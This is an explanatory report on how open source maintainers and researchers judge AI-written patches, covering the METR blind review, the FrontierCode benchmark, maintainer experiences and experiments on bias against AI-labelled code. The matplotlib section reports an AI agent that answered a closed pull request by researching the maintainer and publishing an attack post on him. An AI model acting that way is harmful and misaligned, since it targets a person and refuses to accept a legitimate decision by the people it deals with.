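METR acknowledges that even with the author's name hidden, maintainers might still recognise AI code by its typical mistakes and styles. A maintainer might also recognise a golden patch, since it is already part of the project. Either kind of recognition could make the AI patches look worse. A reviewer who distrusts AI would be harsher on a patch that looked machine-written, and one who recognised a golden patch would probably be inclined to accept it again.

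Recognition can't have helped the golden patches much, because the maintainers turned down a third of them. Suspicion of AI is harder to rule out, but it would have to be extreme to explain the whole result. Suppose the AI patches that passed the tests were as good as the golden ones, so that a reviewer with no suspicions would accept 68% of them. The maintainers accepted about 39%. If they recognised every AI patch, they must have refused 29 in every 100 purely because AI wrote them. If they recognised only half, they must have accepted about one in ten of those, when they would otherwise have accepted two in three. A few maintainers may feel that strongly, but most people who agreed to spend hours reviewing such patches for pay are unlikely to.

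A smaller penalty could still explain part of the difference. Experiments that put different labels on the same code can measure the size of the penalty, but not how often reviewers apply it to unlabeled code.

One check would be to have reviewers guess the source of each patch after giving their verdict. On its form, METR asked maintainers how confident they were in their decision and how long the review took, but not who they thought had written the code. AI patches outnumbered golden ones by more than five to one, so a maintainer who answered "AI" every time would be right about 85% of the time without being able to tell the two apart. A better test than overall accuracy is whether reviewers say "AI" more often for AI patches than for golden ones, and whether they are harsher on human patches that they mistake for AI.

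Researchers could also try to disguise the style, and METR did a little of this by removing leftover debugging files. Going further would be a problem because some of the clues are also faults. In the August trial, the agent wrote a string function that reimplemented a routine already in the library. A maintainer might well take that as a sign of AI, but it is a good reason to request changes whoever wrote it. If researchers cleaned up the code until nobody could guess its origin, they would remove some of the poor judgment they were trying to measure.

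### How FrontierCode turns a maintainer's standards into a rubric

Another way to keep the author out of the decision is to write down the standards before anyone sees a patch, as in FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Every task has a rubric listing the criteria a patch must meet for the maintainer to merge it.

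| What the rubric covers | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Runs tests the agent has not seen; for open-ended tasks, a language model first adapts them to details such as the names used in the patch |
| No damage to existing code; build and style checks | Runs commands in the project and looks for errors |
| Quality of the agent's own tests | Runs them on the old code, where they must fail |
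| Scope | Limits which files and how many lines the patch may change |
| Readability, design and local conventions | A language model compares the patch with written instructions |

The check on the agent's own tests catches a common weakness. A useful test fails on the old code and passes on the new, but some tests pass on both. For example, an agent could fix the calendar library's crash on events without an end time and add a test that opens an ordinary event. That test would have passed before the fix too, so it would not detect the crash if it came back.

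Some criteria are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on before merging. The rest concern qualities such as readability that would not necessarily hold up a merge. A patch that misses any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the percentage of the whole rubric it meets, by weight.

Each author looks for weak spots in the rubric by trying to get a good score with a deliberately bad solution, then writes an unusual but valid one to make sure the rubric accepts it. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer false positives (bad patches that pass) than on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark that relies on tests.

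### A warning split in two

Lu and colleagues published one task in detail, from jsonschema, a C++ project whose code printed warnings in many places. The agent had to create one function, LOG_WARNING, that prints a warning with the prefix "warning:", and use it for every warning.

Some warnings run over several lines, and the maintainer wanted the whole message to go through the new function, LOG_WARNING. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at the time, consistently sent only the first line through it and printed the rest directly to standard error. Users would see the same text either way, so ordinary tests would not catch the difference. But if a maintainer later changed LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line of each warning would go to the file, and the rest would still appear on the screen.

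This is a fair criticism of the model's judgment. Having one function lets maintainers later change how warnings work in one place, and the patch undermines that. The instructions also asked the agent to bring "all warning logs" into the function. The penalty is more questionable. The criterion is a blocker, so the patch scores zero, the same as one that doesn't compile. In a real review, the maintainer would leave a short comment and the contributor would fix the problem in a few minutes. FrontierCode therefore measures how often an agent's first attempt needs no essential correction, which is a stricter standard than whether a project would eventually merge its work.

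### Scores from June to November 2026

Cognition has changed the benchmark twice. Version 1.0 came in three overlapping sets: all 150 tasks (Extended), the 100 hardest (Main) and the 50 hardest (Diamond). According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 scores a run zero if the agent used the internet unfairly, for instance by looking up the solution. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) then introduced tasks from 55% more repositories, more blockers, and reference solutions with 89% more changed lines on average than in version 1.1.

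| Published | Version and set | Best model reported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 1.0 Diamond | Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% |
| June | 1.0 Main | Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.3% |
| June | 1.0 Extended | Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.8% |
| September | 1.1 Main | GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% |
| October | 1.1 Main | Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% |
| October | 2.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% |
| November | 2.0 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% |

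The September scores come from Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), and the November score comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Progress can be measured only between rows with the same version and set. The three June scores belong to a single model, and in October Opus 5.5 had two different scores on the same day, so scores depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Within version 2.0, the best published score rose by 3.6 points in about two weeks. This comparison is still a little uncertain because Cognition published the first score and Anthropic the second.

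Fable 5.2's average score of 49.1% means that at least 49.1% of its patches met every blocker. A patch that misses any blocker scores zero and one that meets them all scores at most 100%, so the average can't be higher than the share that succeeds. If the successful patches averaged 80%, for example, about 61% of all patches would have met every blocker. On tasks chosen to be hard, then, the best public model's first attempt is something a maintainer could merge at least about half the time.

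Cognition has a commercial interest in these results because it sells Devin, and a benchmark on which models alone still struggle helps it argue for products built around them. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), a promotional article about how Cognition uses Claude in Devin, features Silas Alberti, one of FrontierCode's creators. Cognition also keeps most of the tasks private so that models can't train on them, which prevents outsiders from inspecting them. However, the rankings show no obvious favouritism. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, came sixth of eight in the version 2.0 launch results, with 23.9%.

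### What the rubrics add about judgment

FrontierCode 2.0 comes closer than the hand-coded rejections to catching patches that treat only a symptom. Its thoroughness criteria, which Cognition built to catch superficial patches, cover unstated requirements that an agent should infer from the request and the code. For example, if the request describes a bug in one part of the code and a parallel part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both.

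Drawing on its experience with Devin, Cognition similarly writes that models struggle to infer what a user intends, respect limits that nobody stated, and foresee the long-term effects of a change. The LOG_WARNING patch is an example of the last weakness. But Cognition does not report how often models fail each kind of criterion, so we can't tell from the overall scores which weakness is most common.

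FrontierCode launched without scores for human contributors, so we also don't know how well people would do. Its standards are in some ways stricter than those of the projects. In 80% of the version 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, partly because Cognition's checks kept finding cases that the merged code had overlooked. One of its auditing agents found a security hole in code that the project had accepted. Some merged human patches would presumably fail the rubric too, just as METR's maintainers refused a third of the golden patches. A low score therefore shows that an agent fell short of a very careful standard, but it may not show that the agent did worse than the people who usually contribute.

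The rubrics are blind in that they apply to a patch in the same way whoever wrote it. But the people who wrote them knew they were writing them for AI, and may have paid special attention to mistakes they associate with it. A language model grades the more subjective criteria, and its grading could be biased toward certain styles.

### What a set task leaves out

METR's study and FrontierCode both use only tasks that somebody wanted done. METR's study uses SWE-bench issues, all of which the projects went on to fix, and maintainers wrote the FrontierCode tasks themselves. An agent in these tests can't duplicate another contributor's work or build a feature that the project has decided against, so the results don't apply to the many real contributions that are rejected as duplicates.

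These tests also don't cover what happens after the first review. METR recorded the maintainers' comments but did not send them back to the agents, and FrontierCode grades whatever the agent submits. An agent that writes a clumsy first draft but responds well to criticism would do badly on both, although many maintainers would be glad to work with it.

Agents also can't ask a question or decide not to submit. FrontierCode's original task descriptions are a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, because Lu and colleagues want the agent to infer what the maintainer intends. This is a good test of reading a codebase, and inference is often enough. But a lucky guess scores as well as a well-founded one, and an agent gets no credit for asking what a vague request means, as Claude should have done with Ruiz's notes at tldraw.

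## What failures do maintainers describe, and have they changed as agents improved?

Maintainers who write about their own queues describe much of what METR's study and FrontierCode leave out, including which problems agents choose, how much they send, and how they and their operators respond to criticism. Maintainers often write when they are annoyed, so their accounts are a poor guide to how often agents fail. But a few wrote regularly throughout the period, and some are pleased with what they receive, so their accounts can show how the complaints have changed.

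### curl: from invented vulnerabilities to trivial ones

Most of curl's trouble came from security reports rather than pull requests. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) relays Stenberg's explanation that nobody at curl needs to review a pull request until it passes all 200 CI jobs. CI can't check a written claim that the code is insecure, so a person has to investigate each one.

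Some of the bad reports named functions that did not exist, according to a summary of a talk by Stenberg, *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*. Others raised false alarms over strcpy, a standard C function for copying text that is dangerous only if the text may not fit in its destination. A search of the code would have exposed a made-up function in seconds, but neither the chatbot nor the person who sent in the report had checked.

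Other people were getting good results from AI at the same time. In autumn 2025 Joshua Rogers sent curl a long list of possible problems found with a set of AI-assisted tools. Stenberg called them "truly awesome findings", and Willison counted 49 completed PRs from the list in *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*. Stenberg (2025) reported in *Daniel's week* that two of curl's six new reports in one week that December were slop, but that AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities awaiting publication. A skilled user could evidently get far more out of the AI tools of 2025 than the people sending slop did.

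When curl stopped paying for security reports at the end of January 2026, it also moved them from HackerOne, a reporting site used by many projects, to GitHub. *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that the move was a mistake, and curl returned to HackerOne in March. The reports that arrived after that were different, and in April Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos*, "The slop situation is not a problem anymore." According to a summary of that post, curl confirmed about 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, roughly the same share as before the slop arrived, while the number of reports had doubled.

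Ending the payments probably explains some of this, because it removed a reason to make things up. But the same summary mentions a poll in which dozens of other major projects, including the Linux kernel and Firefox, reported the same trend, so better tools were probably responsible for much of it. The improvement wasn't universal, since the Node.js security team still complained at a meeting in April that AI-generated reports often lacked steps to reproduce the problem or presented ordinary bugs as severe threats (Wu and Cheung, 2026, *Trip report*).

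By November curl had a much better test of what AI could find. One of its maintainers had enrolled the project in OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans important open source projects for security problems. The first email announced 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
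| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The completely wrong finding had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. But 41 of the 45 findings pointed to a real problem, which is a big improvement on reports about functions that don't exist. The scanner's main fault was calling ordinary bugs vulnerabilities. The share of "just bugs" was 80%, compared with about 43% in curl's other reports earlier in the year, partly because curl had recently raised its bar for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

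Stenberg also complains that the bugs AI finds tend to be ones no user has ever run into, such as those involving odd combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. He finds the reports far too long, even when the bug is simple. He thinks human reporters are also bad at judging severity, but much better than AI at keeping a report short.

AI-assisted researchers find serious bugs as well as trivial ones. In a May post that Willison (2026) quotes, Stenberg observed that curl had not published a high-severity vulnerability since October 2023. It published another in October 2026, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. Stenberg doesn't credit AI with that discovery, but he wrote soon afterwards that all the hundreds of reports from the last few months had involved AI to some extent.

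### Correct code for the wrong problem

Andrew Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion, a database query engine that developers build into their own products. The project had about 300 open PRs this summer and 500 by mid-October, and the number of accounts opening their first PR each month more than tripled between June and October. On 3 September, one account opened 12 PRs in under three hours. Other accounts had submitted more than 500 PRs.

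Lamb (2026), in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, writes that many PRs arrive with a detailed description of the code but little about the problem it solves. In December, *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) reported that much of the AI-generated code submitted to DataFusion works as written but fixes the wrong problem, fixes something that bothers no one, or hides a symptom without fixing the cause.

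The best example concerns subqueries, which are queries nested inside other queries. Several contributors sent patches that each added a special case to make one more kind of subquery work. Each patch also introduced new bugs that made DataFusion return wrong results. The maintainers stopped accepting these patches and began work on a design that handles the general case. Researchers' coding schemes for rejected PRs had no category for this failure. Each patch did what its description promised, so the pattern was only obvious to someone who had seen several of them.

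Lamb's other examples are PRs that were longer than necessary. One had more than 1,200 changed lines of tests and code. After several rounds of review, the project merged a version with 191 changed lines that showed the change in behaviour much more clearly. In another, Lamb asked the author to read the AI's long comments and restate them in their own words, and the PR shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164. The agents' first versions were usable, but reviewers had to work out how much of the text was unnecessary.

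Lamb adds in a footnote that all three problems are common in PRs written entirely by people. So the account is evidence that agents have these problems, but not that they have them more often than human contributors do. The number of PRs with these problems, however, has clearly changed.

Maintainers may also reject a correct patch because it is trivial. *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* (Neil, 2026) describes three PRs in which Claude had corrected spelling and grammar in code comments. The changes were "harmless and correct", but Neil closed all three without comment, wondering why anyone would choose these out of all the project's known problems, and concluded that the contributor wanted the credit. A researcher counting merges would record three failures by Claude, but the closures reflect both a poor choice of task and a guess about the contributor's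 motives. Neil concedes that the decision may have been unreasonable.

### SwiftTerm and the value of real users

Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a library for adding a terminal window to an app, and has seen AI contributions improve. About 80% of its PRs now involve AI, by de Icaza's estimate. *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, 2026) describes two waves. In the first, people patched their own copies of the library with AI, and the fixes were "fundamentally wrong", covering up symptoms of deeper bugs. One person had run an agent on every open issue at once, and none of the results were worth merging. In the second, over the last year, the fixes have been "pretty much landing in the right ballpark".

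The remaining weakness is that many agents take the shortest path to a passing test without considering the rest of the library. Lamb's complaint about symptoms is similar, but de Icaza is far less bothered, probably partly because of who sends the PRs. He regards every PR as proof that a user ran into a real problem, so even a clumsy patch gives him useful information. Many of DataFusion's new contributors seem not to have run into a problem themselves, and Lamb suspects that some of them gave an agent a prompt like "find and fix bugs in open source projects". He now puts PRs from people who use the software first, because they know which changes are useful and can tell whether their agent's output works.

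De Icaza, who develops with AI, isn't a neutral witness either. Godot had recently rejected a small fix from de Icaza after de Icaza disclosed how it was made. SwiftTerm is also a much smaller target than DataFusion for anyone who wants to build up a GitHub profile. But de Icaza is comparing PRs to the same library over time, and neither of those facts would explain why the fixes improved.

### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

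In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun opened a PR to matplotlib, a Python charting library. The PR addressed an issue labelled "Good first issue", which described a small possible speed-up. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, saw that the account belonged to an AI agent and closed the PR. The agent replied with a link to a blog post in which it accused Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

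Matplotlib refused the agent's change mainly because the project requires a human in the loop for new contributions and had meant the issue as practice for beginners. Shambaugh says in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that writing up the issue took longer than making the change would have. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and too dependent on the machine it ran on to be worthwhile, so they wouldn't have merged anyone's version. The agent can hardly be blamed for that, since a maintainer had suggested the change.

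The agent responded to the policy refusal by researching the maintainer and writing 1,100 words attacking him. It could have accepted the refusal, asked for an exception or offered to help with something else. It later published an apology, but left the attack online and kept sending PRs to other projects.

The agent's anonymous operator eventually came forward and said it had been a "social experiment". The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on its own for long periods, and the operator supervised it very little. When the agent mentioned comments on its PRs, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". A file describing the agent's personality called it a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

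Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. Shambaugh's activity data support the first explanation, since they show the account working day and night for 59 hours, with the attack coming eight hours in. But nobody can verify the operator's story, and the agent could edit its own personality file, so even the operator did not know when the line "Don't stand down" had appeared there.

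If the agent did act alone, both it and the operator were at fault. The operator wrote or tolerated combative instructions and told the agent to handle disagreements by itself. But the same file included "Don't be an asshole" under the heading "The Only Real Rule", and a sensible person with those instructions would not have published the post. This is one incident, and the operator was switching between models from several companies, so it is weak evidence about how any particular model responds to rejection. It does show that an agent can write a plausible patch and still badly misjudge how to behave when a maintainer rejects it.

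### Nineteen thousand lines from a trusted contributor

The dispute at Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, was over a PR from Matteo Collina, a long-standing contributor to the project. Collina opened *Virtual File System for Node.js* (mcollina, 2026) in January 2026 to let programs treat data in memory as if it were files on disk. The PR ran to nearly 19,000 lines in about 80 files, and Collina disclosed that Claude Code had written much of it over Christmas.

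In Adventures in Nodeland's *The DCO Debate* (2026), Collina describes building a feature by choosing the architecture, leaving the repetitive parts to the AI and checking every line. The feature had to intercept more than 164 points in the existing code, and Collina argues that the amount of work had kept anyone from attempting it before. By March, just over half of the changed lines were tests.

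Reviewers had two problems with the 19,000-line PR. The first was the time needed to read it. At an assumed 300 lines an hour, one careful pass would take more than 60 hours. The second, raised by Fedor Indutny, who started a petition against AI-written changes to Node.js's core, was that such code is made to look believable, so it is risky to accept without fully understanding it. Indutny also acknowledged that a long record and deep knowledge of the code make a careless PR less likely, and Collina had both. According to Node Weekly, developers discussing the case on Reddit mostly supported the use of AI but opposed PRs of over 10,000 lines in general.

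The other problem was the design. On the day the PR opened, Joyee Cheung, another Node.js member, wrote that the design seemed to have largely overlooked requirements that the project had collected from users four years earlier, which were public but in a separate repository. In March, a follow-up list in Node.js' *Code Review* marked one issue as critical: the new code ran before Node.js checked whether a program had permission to access a file. The project still had to decide whether those permissions should apply to virtual files.

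Besides reviewability, the petition *No AI code in Node.js Core* raises objections about copyright, the ethics of training data, newcomers' learning and the cost of AI subscriptions, all of which would apply even if the PR were flawless.

Collina had said that the PR could not be split because reviewers had to see the whole design in use to know whether it worked. In May, however, a minimal version was proposed in a separate PR, and the feature shipped as experimental in Node.js 26.4.0. The original PR was still open in July. Reviewers could evidently assess a smaller piece, though building the whole thing first may have helped Collina find the right small version. Wu and Cheung report that after the dispute, Node.js contributors discussed requiring short design documents and a maintainer's agreement before anyone opens a large PR.

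Collina decided to submit 19,000 lines at once, and was responsible for the architecture and for knowing the old requirements. Claude Code could have searched for those requirements too, but Collina was far better placed to know they existed. The agent contributed speed, and Collina says the PR would not have existed without it.

### Was it the agent or the operator?

In the other cases, we can compare the agent with a competent freelancer given the same instructions. Told to "find and fix bugs in open source projects", a good freelancer would find out which bugs mattered to the project and would not send 12 patches in quick succession. If a single agent chose to do that, it showed poor judgment. But if the operator started 12 separate sessions, each agent saw only its own reasonable-looking patch, and the operator alone caused the flood. Lamb can't tell which happened, and usually no other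 outsider can either.

Responses to review are just as hard to attribute. Lamb often gets what looks like an unedited AI reply within minutes of leaving a comment. De Icaza calls people "Promptsplainers" when they paste a maintainer's criticism into a chat session and paste back the output. The operator is clearly at fault for passing on answers without understanding them. The agent's reply may be good or bad, but it is of little use to a maintainer who could have asked an AI directly.

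Before reading a patch, de Icaza runs review commands in Claude and ChatGPT, which routinely find architectural flaws and side effects that the contributor's agent left in. This suggests that agents can often detect faults they don't look for, although the contributor may have used a weaker model. If a similar model can find the flaw when asked for a review, then the agent failed to check its work unprompted, and the operator failed to run one extra command.

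OSS Scanner is the best evidence that operators aren't to blame for every failure. Anthropic, which makes the model, ran the scan itself, and the findings still exaggerated how serious the bugs were. Anthropic could perhaps fix this by changing the scanner's instructions, but curl's experience suggests that judging what matters to users remains hard for AI even with an expert operator.

### Which complaints have faded?

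| Complaint | Earlier accounts | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented problems | Frequent in curl's reports in 2025 | "Practically gone" at curl since spring |
| Fixes that don't work | Normal in early SwiftTerm forks | Usually roughly right at SwiftTerm |
| Patching the symptom | SwiftTerm forks | DataFusion's subqueries; to some extent SwiftTerm |
| Unimportant work | Typo fixes in June 2026 | DataFusion; bugs that no curl user has met |
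| Too much text | curl's invented reports | curl and DataFusion |
| Pasted replies to reviewers | Early SwiftTerm contributors | DataFusion |

The complaints that faded are mostly about things an agent can check by searching for a function, running a program to trigger a bug, or testing a patch. Stenberg notes that AI-assisted reports now often include a working demonstration of the bug, which used to be a difficult part of reporting one. The remaining complaints are about what other people need: whether a bug matters, whether a redesign would be better than a special case, and how much detail a busy reader wants. This matches METR's blind review, where newer Claude models' patches failed less often because they didn't work and more often because of how they were written.

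Some of the remaining complaints may have become visible only because worse problems went away. Nobody discusses how severe a bug is when the report describes a function that doesn't exist. Maintainers, including curl's, have also raised their standards as the number of reports has grown, so a report they would have welcomed in 2024 may now be a nuisance.

Annoyance probably makes the remaining failures look more common than they are. Maintainers rarely write about an AI-assisted patch that was fine, and they may never learn that AI was used if the contributor didn't disclose it. But annoyance can't easily explain why Stenberg stopped complaining about invented reports. In October he was as overloaded as ever and described curl's maintainers as "brought to the brink", yet he still insisted that the reports were typically accurate. People that tired of AI-generated reports have little reason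 to overstate the reports' accuracy, so the evidence that agents improved is stronger than the evidence about how often they still fail.

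## Do reviewers rate the same code lower when told AI wrote it?

Believing that AI wrote a change may lower a maintainer's opinion of it. The provenance penalty is the drop in rating, or in the chance of being merged, that this belief causes for identical code. Several experiments have tested for it. Some found a clear penalty, but two published in 2026 found none. In one small study, people who knew that AI had written the code were better at fixing it.

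### Why the code has to stay the same

If a project merges 80% of the PRs it gets from people and 50% of those it gets from agents, the 30-point difference could come from worse code, harsher reviewing, or both. To separate them, we would need to know what share of the agents' PRs the same reviewers would merge if they believed a person had written them. If that share is 60%, then 20 of the 30 points (80 − 60) come from the PRs themselves, and the other 10 (60 − 50) are the provenance penalty.

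A project's records don't contain that third number, because nobody reviews the same PR twice with two different beliefs about its author. Researchers can estimate it by showing identical code to many reviewers and choosing at random which of them read that AI was involved. Neither the code nor the kind of reviewer can then explain a consistent difference in ratings. (METR's blind review did the reverse, hiding the authors of patches that really were different.)

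Adjusting review records for the size of a change or the author's experience is a weaker substitute for an experiment, because nobody can adjust for everything. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) report on more than two million code reviews at Google. Senior engineers had about 62% lower odds of strong pushback than junior ones, even after adjustment for their time at the company and the properties of the change. When the researchers varied only the job title shown beside identical code, the effect was about a third as large on a common scale. The rest of the difference at Google could reflect better work by senior engineers. The comparison is rough because the records measured pushback and the experiment measured ratings, but it shows how far a difference in review records can overstate bias.

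### Patches from a repair program in 2020

The oldest of these experiments, from 2020, predates language models that could write useful patches. Huang and colleagues recorded the eye movements and brain activity of 37 students as they reviewed pull requests. Each pull request had a label attributing it to a man, a woman or a machine, meaning a program that repairs bugs automatically. The students accepted pull requests with the machine label less often, though *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference as small.

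The participants knew about this bias. According to Butler and colleagues, they acknowledged a bias against machines about three times as strong as their gender bias. They also had reasons for it. Alebachew and Brown (2024), in *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review*, recount that participants called the machine's code "too complex and less understandable", although people had written it. (Later summaries disagree about whether women's PRs did better or worse than men's in this study, but they agree about the machine's.)

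That last detail is a reason for caution about the complaints in maintainers' reviews and blog posts, because reviewers can sincerely describe a fault that the label led them to expect. But the participants were students, and the label described a much cruder tool than a modern coding agent, so the size of the effect in 2020 is weak evidence of its size today.

### Engineers who used AI at a Chinese technology company

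A much larger experiment took place at a Chinese technology company that had installed its own AI coding assistant on every engineer's computer. After a year, only 41% of the engineers had tried it (Çıtak, 2025, *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools*). The researchers suspected that engineers worried about how using it would make them look.

In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) asked 1,026 engineers to evaluate the same Python code, supposedly written by another engineer. The descriptions differed only in whether that engineer was a man or a woman and whether they had used AI.

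Reviewers who read that the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower, with an average of 6.18 instead of 6.80 on an 11-point scale. The difference is 0.31 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

The engineers held AI use mostly against the person and didn't clearly think less of the code. Their code ratings averaged 7.02 in one condition and 6.90 in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. A true difference of up to about a third of a point would also fit the data, so a small penalty on the code remains possible.

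The penalty for using AI was larger for women, who lost 0.83 points, than for men, who lost 0.41. Reviewers who had not adopted the company's assistant deducted 0.90 points, while those who had adopted it did not deduct a significant amount. Men who had not adopted it were harshest on women who used AI, rating them 1.79 points lower.

Engineers seem to expect this. In a separate survey of 919 engineers at the company, 61% of those who expected almost no penalty from their manager used the assistant, compared with 33% of those who expected a large one. Open source contributors who expect a penalty have a similar reason to hide their use of AI. If many do, those who disclose it are an unusual group, and a direct comparison of disclosed and undisclosed PRs is even harder to interpret.

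Researchers have found the same reaction outside software. Schilke and Reimann's *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025) covers tasks ranging from communications to analytics and art. In its 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, people trusted someone less for disclosing AI use, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Butler and colleagues note that the penalty appeared even when the person had used AI only for proofreading. It was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it didn't disappear.

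Schilke and Reimann also found that people lose more trust when someone else exposes their AI use than when they disclose it themselves, whether or not the disclosure was compulsory. So the safest choice for a contributor's reputation is to disclose AI use if a maintainer is likely to find out and to keep quiet otherwise, which is a problem for projects whose disclosure rules depend on honesty.

### Two experiments that found no penalty

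*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) measured reviewers' decisions rather than their opinions. On GitHub, people can attach a suggested revision to a review comment, and others can accept or reject it with a single action. Each of the 385 participants received a change to review that included one such suggestion. The experiment varied whether the suggestion was labeled as human or AI, whether it was correct, and whether the code was simple or complex.

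Because the researchers knew which suggestions were correct, they could distinguish two errors: accepting a bad suggestion and rejecting a good one. Reviewers prejudiced against AI would reject more good suggestions when the label named AI, while reviewers who only became more careful would reject more bad ones. Singh and colleagues found no statistically supported effect of the label on either error. People did accept more incorrect suggestions when the code was complex.

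A penalty of five percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed in this study. If half the participants saw each label and about half of them accepted the suggestion, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly ten points either way.

Butler and colleagues had more data, with 1,788 reviews from 447 Microsoft software engineers who each reviewed the same four pieces of code in October and November 2025. Three pieces contained deliberate bugs. The supposed authors were two junior engineers, Reese and Skylar, and two very senior ones, Leslie and Pat. Within each pair, one author's commit message ended with "AI was used to assist with code generation" and the other's stated that no AI was used. The researchers randomized which author got which statement and which code each author was said to have written.

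After each review, participants rated the code's quality, readability and security, along with the author's competence. The AI sentence made no detectable difference to the ratings of the code or its author. The estimated competence penalty was 0.034 standard deviations (the researchers also report it as a *d* of 0.07), with a 95% confidence interval from a penalty of 0.130 to a bonus of 0.061. A penalty as large as the one at the Chinese company would be about 0.28 on the same scale as the interval, and well outside it.

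Reviewers' opinions of identical code depended on the supposed author's job title, but not on whether that person had used AI. They rated the code as better, more readable and more secure when a senior engineer had supposedly written it, and rated the senior author as more competent by 0.178 standard deviations. Junior reviewers showed this bias about as much as senior ones. Neither the job title nor the AI label changed how many comments reviewers left or whether they would recommend the author for a job.

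### When the label makes people check better

In the experiments so far, reviewers rate the same code whether or not they are told AI wrote it, so a lower rating counts as a penalty. But knowing that AI wrote the code could also help a reviewer look for faults in the right places. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 people at a university three small Java programs containing faulty code from Copilot, which was then mainly an autocomplete tool. One program, for example, tried to set the colour of a lion's feathers. Half the participants knew that Copilot had written the code, and the rest were told nothing about its origin.

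The informed group fixed 57.7% of the bugs on average and the uninformed group 44.6%. The informed group did better on eight of the 12 bugs, equally well on three and worse on one. They also searched more, used Copilot more and reported a heavier mental workload. In interviews, some participants said they adjusted their approach depending on who or what wrote the code. One checked the logic of AI-written code more closely, because Copilot seemed less likely than a person to get small details wrong.

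The label was true, and every part that participants had to check contained a bug, so extra suspicion could only help. We can't tell from this result whether informed reviewers would also have found imaginary faults in good code, as the students reviewing the repair program's supposed patches apparently did. A reviewer who becomes stricter about everything will catch more bugs but also reject more good patches. Researchers can distinguish that from better judgment only by testing reviewers on both good and buggy code, as Singh and colleagues did.

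Of the 14 people in the uninformed group, 11 had not realised that an AI wrote the code. The sample logs in the paper date from autumn 2022, when few people expected to come across unlabelled AI-written code. Reviewers today would presumably be quicker to suspect that an AI wrote it.

### Why the results disagree

| Study | Reviewers | What the label stated | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
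| Huang and colleagues | 37 students | A repair program wrote the patch | Fewer acceptances |
| Tang and colleagues | 28 people at a university | Copilot wrote the code | More bugs fixed, more effort |
| Acar and colleagues | 1,026 engineers in China | An engineer used AI | Author rated less competent, no clear change for the code |
| Schilke and Reimann | Over 5,000 people, outside software | A person used AI | Less trust in the person |
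| Singh and colleagues | 385 developers | AI wrote the suggestion | None found on acceptance |
| Butler and colleagues | 447 engineers at Microsoft | An engineer used AI | None found on author or code |

Reviewers' own use of AI probably explains the biggest conflict in the results, between the Chinese company and Microsoft. At the Chinese company, the penalty was 0.46 standard deviations among reviewers who had not adopted the assistant and 0.02 among those who had, according to Butler and colleagues. At Microsoft, 97.8% of participants used AI to write code at least occasionally. If the Chinese company's figures applied there, the average penalty would be 0.022 × 0.46 + 0.978 × 0.02, or about 0.03. The Microsoft study was too small to detect an effect of that size, and its result is consistent with one.

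It doesn't follow that the penalty will fade as more people use AI, because the engineers weren't randomly assigned to adopt the assistant. Those who disliked AI may have avoided it and also looked down on people who used it, so making them use it might not reduce the penalty. Butler and colleagues interpret Schilke and Reimann as predicting that the penalty will last, but Schilke and Reimann leave the question open in *Being honest about using AI work makes people trust you less*, a University of Arizona article for a general audience.

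At the Chinese company, each engineer saw only one version of the description, whereas everyone at Microsoft saw two authors who had used AI and two who had not. An attentive Microsoft participant could therefore have guessed what the study was about and made a point of treating the authors equally. Microsoft participants also emailed their results to the study's coordinator, and because the company sells AI coding tools, some may have preferred not to look hostile to AI.

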